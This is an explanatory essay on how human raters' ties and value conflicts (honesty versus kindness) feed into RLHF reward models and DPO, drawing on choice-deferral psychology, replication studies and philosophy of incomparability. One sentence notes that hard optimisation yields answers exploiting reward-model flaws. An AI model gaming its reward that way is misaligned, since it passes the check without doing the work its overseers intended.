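# Decisional conflict in human raters and its effect on learned AI values

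## How raters' comparisons become a model's values

Decisional conflict is the state of a person who has strong reasons for each of two options and cannot choose between them. It now matters in practice because developers train AI models partly on human comparisons. A rater, or annotator, reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and a large collection of these marks shapes how the finished model answers everyone else. Many comparisons are easy, but others set one value against another, such as honesty against kindness, and a rater may want to decline or to call the two answers even. Some question formats allow that, while a forced choice requires the rater to pick one.

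The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits it with the success of ChatGPT and says it is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers now do much of this training with a newer kind of reinforcement learning. Comparisons matter most for qualities that a program can't check. Lambert gives the example of two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, and the other acknowledges the stress before giving advice.

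Companies still collect such judgements. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for post-training. A model's values also come from sources other than human raters. Anthropic also trains its models towards a written constitution, and preference labels can come from other AI models (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

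### From a choice to a score

For example, a user asks for an opinion of a weak manuscript that they will submit tomorrow. Answer A describes the faults bluntly and accurately, while answer B is kind and leaves them out. A rater reads the user's message (the prompt) and both answers, then picks one, and the dataset gains a record of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Developers ask for a comparison because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which has the same title as Lambert's book.

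Engineers next use these records of comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. They usually build one by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. In LLaMA 70B, according to the dimensions Liu and colleagues list, the internal summary of a prompt and its answer consists of 8,192 numbers. The new layer compresses these into one by taking a weighted sum.

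The scores have to predict what raters choose. The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that raters will choose A half the time. The prediction rises to 73% if A leads by 1, 88% if it leads by 2, and 95% if it leads by 3.

Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. The penalty for each comparison, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the rater picks the blunt answer A while the current scores put B ahead by 1. The formula gave that choice a 27% chance, so the loss is 1.31, and training raises A's score relative to B's. If A had already led by 3, the loss would have been 0.05 and the scores would barely have changed.

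The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore concludes that developers should judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it leads to, rather than read its raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

### From scores to behaviour

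Developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model produces answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, hard optimisation tends to produce answers that exploit its flaws. Developers therefore subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from the version they started with (the reference model).

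This trade-off has an exact ideal solution, which Liu and colleagues write out. The probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(score/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. For two answers to the same prompt, it follows that

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp((score A − score B)/τ)

When τ is 1 and A leads by 2, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of about 7.4. When neither leads, the odds stay the same as in the reference model. Real training only approximates this solution.

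Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, works backwards from the ideal solution. In that solution, scores determine the trained model's probabilities, so the probabilities can also be used to recover the scores. An answer's implied score is τ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for both answers to a prompt and so cancels when they are compared. Developers put these implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the raters' choices. According to Lambert, the method caught on in late 2023, once developers had found that it needed a lower learning rate. DPO is simpler to run, but Liu and colleagues note that it still assumes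 a single underlying score for each answer. Any effect this assumption has on ties therefore also occurs under DPO.

### Two ties with the same score difference

Suppose the rater cares about both honesty and kindness, finds a strong reason for each answer in the manuscript pair, and marks them even. The answers in the next pair are identical except that one has "begin" where the other has "start". The rater marks those even as well.

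A simple way to record a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on learning simulated environments from preferences, uses the labels 0 and 1 for a preference one way or the other and 0.5 for "equally preferred". With a label of 0.5, the loss is smallest when the formula predicts 50%, which happens only when the two scores are equal. Both of the rater's ties therefore train the reward model towards equal scores, for blunt truth and kind omission just as for "begin" and "start". Some extensions of the formula instead give ties a probability of their own.

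Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show which information is lost. They model a person as having several weighted priorities, and they keep separate totals of the evidence for A over B and for B over A. If honesty and kindness each have a weight of one half, honesty favours the blunt answer by 0.8, and kindness favours the gentle one by 0.8, then both totals are 0.4. For the synonym pair, both are 0.

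| Pair | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Synonym | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum measures how much is at stake for the person, and it distinguishes the two pairs, which the difference does not. Flanigan and Si prove that score-based models, including Bradley–Terry, are a special case of their own model in which responses depend only on the difference. In their runaway trolley example, choosing between your mother and a thousand strangers produces conflict, while choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag produces indifference. The two totals are a modelling device that nobody has measured in a rater, although Flanigan and Si connect them to a line of psychology that treats favourable and unfavourable evaluations as separate quantities rather than two ends of one scale.

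A reward model processes the text of both pairs, so it can learn different things from the two ties, and the manuscript tie is the one that causes trouble. In the survey's linear reward model, the score is a weighted sum of features. If A has three more units of honesty and B has three more units of kindness (the units are invented), a score difference of zero forces the two weights to be equal. The model then trades one unit of honesty for one unit of kindness, and it uses the same weights to score answers to other prompts, such as a patient's question about a diagnosis. The synonym tie implies only that the choice of word carries no weight, which is probably true. A large neural network can learn a rate that varies with the context, so the manuscript tie will affect other prompts less directly, but the network still has to learn some rate for the manuscript.

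Maybe the rater had that rate in mind. Or maybe the rater had none, and the answers were incomparable, meaning that neither was better and they were not equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that a theory that assumes complete preferences rules out incomparability.

When two answers have equal scores, ideal training leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference model. If the reference model was ten times as likely to give the kind answer about the manuscript as the blunt one, the trained model will be too. This doesn't matter when the choice is between "begin" and "start". But in the manuscript case, the trained model strongly favours one answer to a question the rater could not settle, because the reference model happened to favour it.

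What does a rater mean by calling two answers even, and how should the training algorithm and its designers treat that judgment?

### A torn rater and a divided group

A score difference of zero can also arise when no rater is torn. Suppose 100 raters judge the manuscript pair under forced choice, and 50 pick each answer. The raters may find the question easy but disagree with each other, with 50 putting honesty first and always picking A, and the other 50 putting kindness first and always picking B. Or all 100 may agree on the substance but be torn individually, and pick at random because they have to choose. In both cases, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data best with equal scores.

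Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish such groups, however many are collected. They also consider a group of raters who are willing to choose but choose at random. Asking the same rater the same question twice and letting raters decline would together distinguish all of these groups. Their model predicts the following results.

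| What lies behind the even split | Forced choices | Raters who switch when asked again | Raters who decline if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed camps | 50/50 | 0% | 0% |
| Every rater torn | 50/50 | 50% | 100% |
| Willing raters, random choices | 50/50 | 50% | 0% |

Lopsided results have the same problem. A 70/30 split in favor of A among 100 raters could mean that 70 firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. It could also mean that 40 prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 60 would rather not choose but split evenly when they have to.

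These results come from a proof and synthetic data, so the clean percentages in the table are a best case. The model assumes that a reluctant rater picks either option with equal probability, and picks independently when asked again. Real raters may remember and repeat their first answer, which would make a group of conflicted raters look like two groups with opposing preferences. They may also favor one option under pressure. Saravanan and colleagues argue that this would make forced choices even harder to interpret, because the bias would be mistaken for a preference.

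The distinction matters in practice because the usual fixes address disagreement between raters. Standard training assumes that all raters share one set of preferences, and Liu and colleagues review two ways to relax this assumption. Some researchers give each rater a reliability number that multiplies the score difference. This doesn't help with a torn rater, whose score difference is zero and stays zero when multiplied. It may even do harm, because if the number is the same for every prompt, a careful rater who wavers only on hard cases will be scored as less reliable overall. Other researchers fit personalised reward models, with different scores for different raters or groups. This works well for the two camps, because A can score higher for one and B for the other. But a torn rater's personal reward model still gives each answer a single score, and the two scores are still equal. Flanigan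 and Si see the problem across people as finding a fair rule for trading off their values, and the problem within one person as learning how that person wants to reconcile their own.

Letting raters decline to choose solves only part of this problem. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, ties, abstentions, refusals and incomparability all fall into one category, so a rater who is indifferent between synonyms and one who is torn over the manuscript give the same response. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) proposes separating indifference, incomparability caused by conflicting objectives, and abstention. A learner can use these distinctions only if conflict detectably affects what raters do.

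## Whether people defer more when options trade off

A torn rater may put the choice off or decline to make it, which psychologists call choice deferral. If conflict makes people defer more, then a refusal to choose is some evidence of conflict. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether conflict has this effect since the early 1990s, mostly on shoppers rather than raters, but a large set of replications has since cast doubt on their main finding.

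Tversky and Shafir (1992) proposed in *Choice under Conflict* that people are more likely to delay a choice, or to look for new options, when conflict is high than when it is low. This contradicts the classical theory of value maximisation, in which a person gives every option a value and chooses the one valued most.

Suppose deferral is one more option with its own value. Someone who can swap a small payment for a pen keeps the payment if they value it more than the pen. If a second pen is also on offer, they keep the payment only if they value it more than either pen. Anyone who keeps the payment when offered two pens would also keep it when offered only the first, so adding the second pen can't raise the share of people who keep the payment.

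Tversky and Shafir ran this experiment with real pens. 25% of people kept the default when offered one pen, and 53% did when offered two. In another study, about a sale on CD players, 46% of participants deferred when the two players had different advantages, compared with 24% when the second was inferior to the first. Value maximisation predicts the reverse or no difference, because a second player should attract extra buyers only if some people prefer it to the first. Other participants saw pairs of gambles or apartments, and could pay to add another gamble or search for another apartment. They sought another option more often when the two traded off than when one was better in every respect.

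A value maximiser could still defer more when a second option is added if that option raised the expected value of waiting. Someone who sees two attractive apartments, for example, may infer that the market has many good ones and that it is worth looking further. This objection applies less to the pen study, because people who kept the payment weren't waiting for a better pen.

### Near-equal options and hard trade-offs

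Two options can trade off on many features or few, and either way they can be close or far apart in overall attractiveness. *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option* (Dhar, 1997) varied these two things separately. In the first of its seven studies, 190 students considered buying speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and a shaver. Some saw one product of each kind. Others also saw a second product, which was either about as attractive as the first but different on two or four features, or clearly worse. Everyone could decline to buy and instead gather information or look for other products. The results below are averaged over the four products.

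| What the students saw | Share who deferred |
|---|---|
| One product | 41% |
| A second, about as attractive, differing on two features | 53% |
| A second, about as attractive, differing on four features | 51% |
| A second, clearly inferior | 28% |

People deferred more often when a near-equal product was added and less often when an inferior one was added. But they deferred no more with four trade-offs than with two, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people defer to avoid trade-offs. Dhar concluded that people defer when they can't tell which option they prefer because the options are so close in overall attractiveness.

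This matters for reward models because they already represent closeness in overall attractiveness as a small score difference. If closeness alone drives deferral, a refusal to choose shows only that the difference is near zero. It can't supply the quantity missing from Flanigan and Si's model, the sum of the evidence on both sides. Dhar mentions an exception to the pattern. When the options are almost identical and little depends on the choice, as with two cans of Coke, people are indifferent, and Dhar expects them to choose at random rather than defer.

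The second study addressed the objection about waiting. All 300 students first looked through the same five products, so they learned nothing new about the market from the smaller set they saw afterwards. Deferral still rose from about 36% with one product to 47% with two near-equal ones, but it was only 18% when the second product was inferior.

In the third study, 30 students thought aloud. When the options were nearly equal, students who deferred voiced about as many favourable thoughts about one option as the other (2.6 and 2.4 on average), while those who chose were more one-sided (2.6 and 1.4). The students who deferred also thought for longer, voicing an average of 5.2 thoughts in total. Those who deferred even though one option was clearly better voiced only 2.2. The sample is small, but it suggests that people can defer after weighing strong reasons for both options or after hardly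 weighing anything. A record of the deferral alone would look the same in both cases.

Dhar then kept the products the same but asked some students to rate how each feature affected their choice before they chose. These students deferred 17 percentage points more often than students who only read the descriptions. Rating the features made the two products closer in overall attractiveness but did not make them seem more similar. Similarly, a developer who asks raters for separate marks on honesty and kindness before the overall comparison might get more refusals to choose from the same people on the same answers. In a later study, the effect of closeness shrank after participants had practised trading features off against money.

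Trading honesty against kindness is more uncomfortable than trading bass against treble. Luce (1998) studied consumers facing emotionally hard choices like this and found that people may be more likely to defer when a trade-off is difficult than when it is easy. Of the classic results, this is the closest to the manuscript case.

### Forty replications

Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, revisited all of this work. They reexamined published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total, some repeating an original design and others testing the same idea in a new way (conceptual replications). They retested three predictions: people should defer more when two options trade off than when there is only one option, more than when one of two options dominates (is better in every respect), and more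 when trade-offs are difficult than when they are easy. They report that their results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. In their view, researchers still need to find a robust link between experimental manipulations of conflict and deferral.

Simonson co-chaired Dhar's dissertation, so this verdict doesn't come from hostile outsiders. It also rests on far more data. Dhar's first study had about 50 students in each group, so an 11-point difference for a single product is barely larger than its standard error of about 10 percentage points. Only the speakers reached the conventional 5% significance level on their own, and Dhar got a clear result by pooling four products. The replications averaged about 670 participants each, which would reduce the standard error to about 4 points if they were split into two equal groups.

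Small published studies can also overstate an effect on average, even if every researcher is honest. This happens when journals mostly publish significant results, because a small study reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be large. The 2023 paper cites work on p-curves, which use the distribution of published p-values to check for this selection. Because the original estimates may be inflated in this way, the replications deserve more weight, and the classic effect is not an established fact about people.

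Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015), in *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, had already found the opposite of one classic result. They asked 603 people to imagine looking for an apartment. Some saw one apartment at $780 a month, and others also saw a slightly better located one at $820. With one apartment, 68% preferred to wait, compared with 47% with two. In a nearly identical experiment with 607 people, they set the second apartment's rent at $840, based on pilot testing, to make the choice harder. This time 67% preferred to wait with one apartment and 55% with two. In both experiments the second option reduced deferral, as value maximisation allows.

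Conflict could explain the rise from 47% to 55%, but so could the higher price, since a value maximiser would also be less likely to take the apartment at $840 than at $820. Many attempts to manipulate conflict have this problem, because making a trade-off harder usually means changing how good an option is.

Perhaps the replications failed because conflict doesn't make people defer, or perhaps it does but the experiments produced very little of it. Few people now agonise over CD players, and someone who only imagines renting an apartment may not feel torn at all. The conceptual replications make the second explanation harder to defend, because they didn't depend on the old material. Even if it is right, it is little help to developers who want to interpret refusals, since a rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question may feel no more torn than those participants did.

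Dhar and Simonson (2003) proposed that when people may decline to choose, the no-choice option takes more of its share from certain options, particularly middling or compromise ones. In a forthcoming commentary, *A Reexamination of the Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, Evangelidis reports nine preregistered replications that support only some of their hypotheses. No-choice options didn't systematically draw share from particular alternatives. This suggests that letting raters decline need not distort the comparisons they still make, although these studies also involved consumer choices.

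### Other reasons to defer

Krijnen and colleagues mainly studied the importance of the decision. In seven experiments, they changed how much depended on a decision and kept the options the same. The percentages are the shares of participants who deferred.

| Decision | Less important | More important |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement plan affecting 3% or 80% of retirement income | 69% | 87% |
| The same, with freedom to switch plans at any time | 65% | 79% |
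| Laptop that the buyer can or can't return | 21% | 33% |
| Training course with almost no effect or a huge effect on a career | 13% | 25% |
| Apartment for two months or two years (alternative at $820) | 49% | 66% |
| Apartment for two months or two years (alternative at $840) | 54% | 69% |
| Apartment for two months or two years, with one dominant option | 40% | 46% |

In the first two experiments, participants saw a single plan, so conflict between plans could not have caused the deferral. The effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, where waiting couldn't bring new information and cost half the participants a discount. Krijnen and colleagues conclude that people take importance as a cue to spend more time. Only the last experiment, which included a dominant option, showed no significant effect. This is weak evidence that the effect disappears when one option is dominant, because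 with 300 participants an observed difference of 6 points is compatible with a true difference of 15.

Importance and difficulty are hard to separate completely. In the first experiment, people in the 80% group expected a harder decision (72 out of 100, compared with 50 in the other group). They gave that rating before they saw the plan, so the expectation came from the stakes. The same tendency would lead raters to refuse a question about a diagnosis more often than one about a birthday card, even if the two answers about the diagnosis involved no value conflict.

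People also defer when no option is good enough. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) lists this among eight effects that a theory of deferral should explain. When the difference in value is the same, people are more likely to defer a choice between two poor options than between two good ones. A rater who faces two bad answers may decline to choose for the same reason. *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* (Berens and Funke, 2020) treats deciding later and refusing both options as different forms of avoidance, but a single "can't choose" button would record both as the same response.

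People may defer because they run out of time or patience before finding the best option, or because they judge the set as a whole and find its value low. Psychologists haven't settled which mechanism matters more. *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Choice Deferral*, by Oberbauer, Su and colleagues, describes an eye-tracking experiment designed to compare the two. Participants pick their favourite product from some sets, judge the overall value of others, and have the option to defer their choice in a third condition. If their eyes move during deferral as they do when judging overall value, that would favour the second explanation. Participants have to return to every deferred choice at the end, so deferring doesn't save them any work.

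### Running out of time

Bhatia and Mullett worked out the first account in detail. They start from models, common in research on perception and simple choices, in which a person collects evidence bit by bit until one option has enough.

At each moment the person attends to one attribute, such as honesty. The chance of attending to an attribute grows with the total amount of it across the options, so adding an honest answer to the set makes honesty more likely to come to mind. The person then updates a running preference for every option:

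preference for A now = d × A's previous preference − l × the other options' previous preferences + value of the attended attribute in A + noise

The parameter d makes older evidence fade, and l lets a strong option suppress the others. The person chooses the first option whose preference reaches a threshold Q. If deferral is allowed and no option has reached Q by a time limit T, the person defers. Under forced choice there is no time limit, so the process continues until an option reaches Q.

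In the manuscript example, with fading, suppression and noise switched off, the rater is equally likely at each moment to think about honesty, which adds 10 to the blunt answer A, or kindness, which adds 10 to the kind answer B. If the threshold is 50 and the limit is eight moments, the rater picks the matching answer as soon as either value has come to mind five times. They defer only if honesty and kindness come up four times each, which happens 27% of the time.

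| Change to the example | Chance of deferral |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| One answer is better: A gains 10 for honesty and 4 for kindness, B gains 6 for kindness | 14% |
| Both answers are worse: each gains 9 instead of 10 | 71% |
| Less time: six moments instead of eight | 78% |

In this model people defer when their preferences build up too slowly, which can happen for several reasons, even without conflict. Suppose two identical answers each gain 5 at every moment, whichever value the rater thinks about. After eight moments both stand at 40, still below the threshold, so the rater always defers. If each gains 10 instead, both reach the threshold at the fifth moment and the rater never defers. Two answers that mean the same thing could therefore lead a rater either to defer or to make a quick, arbitrary choice, depending on how good the answers are and how high the rater sets the threshold.

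The model also predicts that when people may defer, the time limit cuts off the choices that would take a long time if they had to choose. Bhatia and Mullett confirmed the predicted relations in an experiment in which the same people chose with and without the option to defer. This is better support than the model's ability to reproduce the eight effects, because the model was built to reproduce them. Those effects also include the dominance and closeness results from the 1990s, which are now in doubt, and the claims of Dhar and Simonson that replicated only in part.

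In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis found across five studies that time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high, but not when it was low. If people deferred because they ran out of time, hurrying them should have increased deferral. Dhar and Nowlis explain that hurried people turn to simpler rules, in which an advantage on one feature can't make up for a disadvantage on another. A hurried rater might just pick the more accurate answer and ignore its tone.

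The accumulation model can fit this if time pressure lowers the threshold as well as the limit. In the manuscript example, a rater with six moments and a threshold of 30 never defers, because either honesty or kindness must come up at least three times. But the model doesn't predict how far a person in a hurry will lower the threshold, so it could have fit the opposite result too. Dhar and Nowlis's result also depends on a contrast between high and low conflict, and the 40 replications give some reason for caution about such contrasts.

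### A formula for deferral

The Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a refusal. Gerasimou (2020), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, extends the same family of formulas to cover one. In a revised version from 2026, each option has a positive strength, and the chance of choosing A from a set is

P(A) = (strength of A / total strength of all options)^p

When p is 1, the chances add up to 1 and nobody defers. For two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, with strength equal to exp(score). When p is greater than 1, the chances add up to less than 1 and the remainder is the chance of deferral.

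The case p = 2 can be read as the person making the comparison twice, independently, and choosing only if both attempts favour the same option. With two options, the results depend on the difference between A's score and the other option's.

| A's lead | Chooses A | Chooses B | Defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 7% | 39% |
| 2 | 78% | 1% | 21% |
| 3 | 91% | 0.2% | 9% |

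Deferral is highest when the options are equal. People who do choose also pick the leading option more often than under forced choice. When A leads by 1, Bradley–Terry gives it 73% of choices, while here it gets 88% of the choices people make.

Under the formula, adding options can also raise or lower deferral. In Gerasimou's example, with p = 2 and two options of strengths 10 and 0.1, the predicted deferral rate is about 2%. Adding a third option of strength 9.9 raises it to about 50%, because the person now has two strong candidates. Adding a fourth of strength 100 lowers it to 29%.

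Within any pair, though, this formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If the two answers about the manuscript have equal scores, and so do the "begin" and "start" answers, the formula predicts 50% deferral for both pairs. Gerasimou acknowledges that economists usually interpret equal values as indifference, and prefers the word "value" to "utility" partly for that reason. But this choice of word doesn't help distinguish the two ties.

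The formula belongs to a wider class, the decision-conflict logit, which is more useful here:

P(A) = value of A / (value of A + value of B + D)

D is the value of deferring, and it can differ from one set of options to the next. Suppose every answer has a value of 1. If D is 2 for the manuscript pair, people defer half the time, and if D is 0.1 for the synonyms, they defer about 5% of the time. The answers have equal values in both cases, so the difference in deferral comes only from D. The relative odds of A and B don't depend on D, which agrees with Evangelidis's finding that no-choice options don't systematically take share from particular alternatives.

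To estimate D for a particular pair, though, a developer has to see how often people decline it, and the estimate measures conflict only if nothing else makes them decline. Gerasimou's models therefore assume that a person offered a single option always takes it. But 41% of the students offered one product in Dhar's first study deferred, as did about two thirds of the participants offered one apartment in the experiments of Krijnen and colleagues. Gerasimou acknowledges that the assumption is sometimes false, and makes it to separate difficulty from other causes of deferral, such as unattractive options.

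The formula has some support in data. Gerasimou fitted it to film choices from Bhatia and Mullett's experiment, using each participant's own ratings of the films, and it often did better than a standard formula that gives deferral the same value in every set. Such an association could be real even if the experimental manipulations don't replicate, because it relies on natural variation in ratings rather than artificially created conflict. But the ratings measure how good each film is overall, so the fit supports a link between deferral and how close the films are in overall value.

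### From shoppers to raters

Even if the classic effect is real and carries over to raters at full strength, most refusals could come from comparisons without a value conflict. If one comparison in five involves a conflict, and raters decline at the rates from the CD player study (46% with conflict and 24% without), then among 1,000 comparisons, the 200 with a conflict would produce 92 refusals and the other 800 would produce 192. Only 32% of refusals would then involve a value conflict. In the other 108 conflicted comparisons, raters would make a choice, which would look like an ordinary preference in the data. If conflict has no effect on deferral, the 32% drops to 20%, the same as the share of all comparisons that involve a conflict, so a refusal would not be evidence of conflict.

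So a refusal alone is at best weak evidence of conflict, and may be none. It could be more informative when combined with other data. Dhar's students who deferred between close options had thought about both at length, while those who deferred despite a clear favourite had not, so the time a rater takes might help separate a hard choice from a dismissal.

Rating AI answers differs from shopping in ways that affect these conclusions. A shopper who defers may find a better apartment next week, but a rater will probably never see the same pair again and gains nothing by waiting, so raters lack one common reason to defer. Raters also always see two answers, so the comparison between one option and two, which produced the effect with the pens, doesn't arise. The relevant comparisons for raters are between a trade-off and a dominant option, and between hard and easy trade-offs, but the 2023 replications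 cast doubt on the effects in those comparisons too.

Doctors are a closer parallel to raters than shoppers are, because they make professional judgements on someone else's behalf, while shoppers live with what they buy. Gerasimou recounts a study by Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) in which doctors were willing to prescribe the only available drug for a condition, but some prescribed nothing when there were two. More was at stake in these decisions than in most ratings, and the study compares one option with two, so the doubts about that design apply here as well. Moral choices may be closer still to a conflict between honesty and kindness, and some researchers have let people explicitly report indecision when making them.

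If Dhar and Nowlis are right about time pressure, raters who have to work quickly will less often decline to choose when conflict is greatest, and will instead record a preference for whichever answer does better on the first value that comes to mind.

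## How indifference, incomparability and uncertainty differ

Someone who can't choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome doesn't necessarily think the two are equally good. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, the traveller is also offered the trip to Rome with a free drink, which is better than Rome without it. If the traveller had thought Paris and Rome exactly equal, they would prefer Rome with the drink to Paris. A traveller who still can't choose between those two apparently never thought the original trips were equal.

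Savage used small bonuses to distinguish preference from indifference. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang credits Ronald de Sousa with turning the idea, in 1974, into an argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. If that is right, a rater who marks the two answers about the manuscript as even could be in any of six situations.

| What lies behind the tie | What is true of the two answers |
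|---|---|
| Equal value | They are exactly as good as each other |
| An unnoticed difference | One is slightly better, but the rater can't tell |
| Ignorance | One is better, but which one depends on something the rater doesn't know |
| Vagueness | "Better" is too imprecise to settle which one is better |
| Incomparability | Neither is better, and they are not equally good |
| Parity | As with incomparability, but a fourth kind of comparison still holds between them |

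Equal scores in a reward model are correct for the first case and nearly correct for the second, but they may be badly wrong for the other four.

Philosophers define "incomparable" in different ways. Joseph Raz calls any two options incomparable, or incommensurable, if neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025) explains that Chang counts them as incomparable only if no comparison of any kind holds, and so treats parity separately. Chang also sets aside comparisons that make no sense, such as whether the number four is tastier than fried eggs. A rater who has to say which of two sorting programs is kinder might mark a tie only because the question makes no sense.

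### The small-improvement argument

Let A be the blunt answer about the manuscript and B the kind one. Let A+ be the blunt answer with one friendly sentence added at the end. The argument has three premises:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, either could replace the other in any comparison, so if A+ is better than A, it must also be better than B. This contradicts premise 3, so A and B are not equally good. By premise 1, neither is better than the other.

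The argument fails at premise 3 for the synonym pair. Adding a friendly sentence to the answer with "begin" makes it better than the answer with "start", as it should if the two were equal before. A rater torn over the manuscript pair will probably stay torn, because one friendly sentence does little to soften the faults listed above it. Raz's example was the choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. If neither is better, a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), trace the current debate to Raz, who called this resistance to small improvements the mark of incommensurability.

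The argument works only if the standard of comparison stays the same throughout. A is better on honesty and B is better on kindness, but the rater is torn only about which answer is better overall for this user. Paying the rater a dollar to pick A would make picking it more attractive without improving the answer, so it would not test how the two answers compare overall.

Premise 2 seems true, since A+ is as honest as A and a little kinder. It could still fail, because the parts of an answer affect one another. For example, "Good luck tomorrow!" might read as sarcasm after a page of harsh criticism. Most of the dispute is about premises 1 and 3.

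### Small differences and missing facts

A rater can report what the premises describe even if every answer has a precise value. Suppose A is worth 5 points, B is worth 5.8 and A+ is worth 6.2, and the rater notices only differences larger than 1. The rater can't tell whether A or B is better, sees that A+ is better than A, and can't tell whether A+ or B is better. But B is better than A, and A+ is better than B, so premises 1 and 3 are both false, even though the example involves no conflict.

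Chang replies by making the improvement bigger. *Hard Choices* uses a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, in which the pie gains a dollop of whipped cream. If that is too little to notice, Chang adds a second dollop and a pinch of cinnamon. A bigger improvement does help with the rater above. A and B can't be more than 1 point apart, or the rater would have noticed, so any improvement of more than 2 points must put A+ noticeably ahead of B.

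But the calculation assumes that the rater can notice equally small differences in both comparisons, and two versions of one answer are surely easier to compare than two different answers. If the rater notices a 1-point difference between two versions but only differences above 5 points between different answers, improving one of the different answers by up to 10 points could still leave them undecided. A tie that remains after a friendly sentence is added to one answer is therefore weak evidence against an unnoticed difference, and a tie that remains after a substantial improvement is better evidence.

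Missing facts produce the same pattern. The blunt answer, A, might be 3 points better than B if the user has time to revise tonight and 3 points worse if not, and the rater doesn't know which is the case. Adding a friendly sentence worth half a point gives A+, which is either 3.5 points better than B or 2.5 points worse, so the rater still can't tell which answer is better.

The rater's response should depend on how the question is worded. If the question is which answer to send given what the rater knows, the rater should choose A+, which at even odds is now ahead by half a point on average. A rater who knows all the facts but is torn between honesty and kindness could stay undecided under either wording. Few raters have such exact odds in mind, so the contrast would be weaker in real data.

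Some philosophers, including Donald Regan, think that hard comparisons in general could be like this, with an answer that people don't know. Chang has two replies. The first is that on some questions you are the authority, give or take a margin of error, such as which dessert tastes better to you right now, or whether a week of severe pain would be worse for you than a year of moderate headaches. If you find that neither is worse and that they aren't equal, there is no further fact to discover.

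The second reply is that acting doesn't require knowledge. People leave for work without proof that they turned off the kitchen lights, because they are certain enough given what is at stake. Chang argues that they can likewise be certain enough that neither of two careers is better and that the two are not equally good.

Chang extrapolates from these cases to hard choices in general, a less secure step that is particularly doubtful for raters. A rater can say with authority which answer they would like to receive, but not which would serve a stranger with a weak manuscript. Ignorance is therefore a more plausible explanation of ties in rating data than of indecision over dessert. Telling raters more about the user should remove some of the ties that ignorance causes, but not those that occur because a rater is torn about the values themselves.

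### When "better" is vague

John Broome argues, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, that options which seem incommensurable are cases where "better" is vague. He illustrates this with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple, each compared with a reddish orange. Colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange and those at the purple end definitely aren't, but "redder" is too vague to give a definite answer for some in between.

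Broome analyses vagueness through sharpenings, which are the acceptable ways of making a vague expression precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. In the manuscript case, suppose A scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, B scores 2 and 8, and the friendly sentence raises A's kindness to 2.5. Suppose also that "the better answer" doesn't fix how much honesty counts. Each sharpening gives honesty a weight from 40% to 60%, and kindness gets the rest.

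| Weight on honesty | A's lead over B | A+'s lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A+ beats A on every reading, so premise 2 is definitely true. But premises 1 and 3 are never true together, because premise 1 requires a lead of exactly zero, which occurs only at a weight of 50%, and at that weight A+ beats B. On this view, people who accept both premises see that neither A nor B is clearly better and wrongly conclude that neither is better.

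Given this objection, the small-improvement argument alone can't establish incomparability, but some options may still be incomparable. Raz accepted both incomparability and indeterminacy, and attributed the indeterminacy to language in general. Broome has a stronger argument, which is meant to show that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability.

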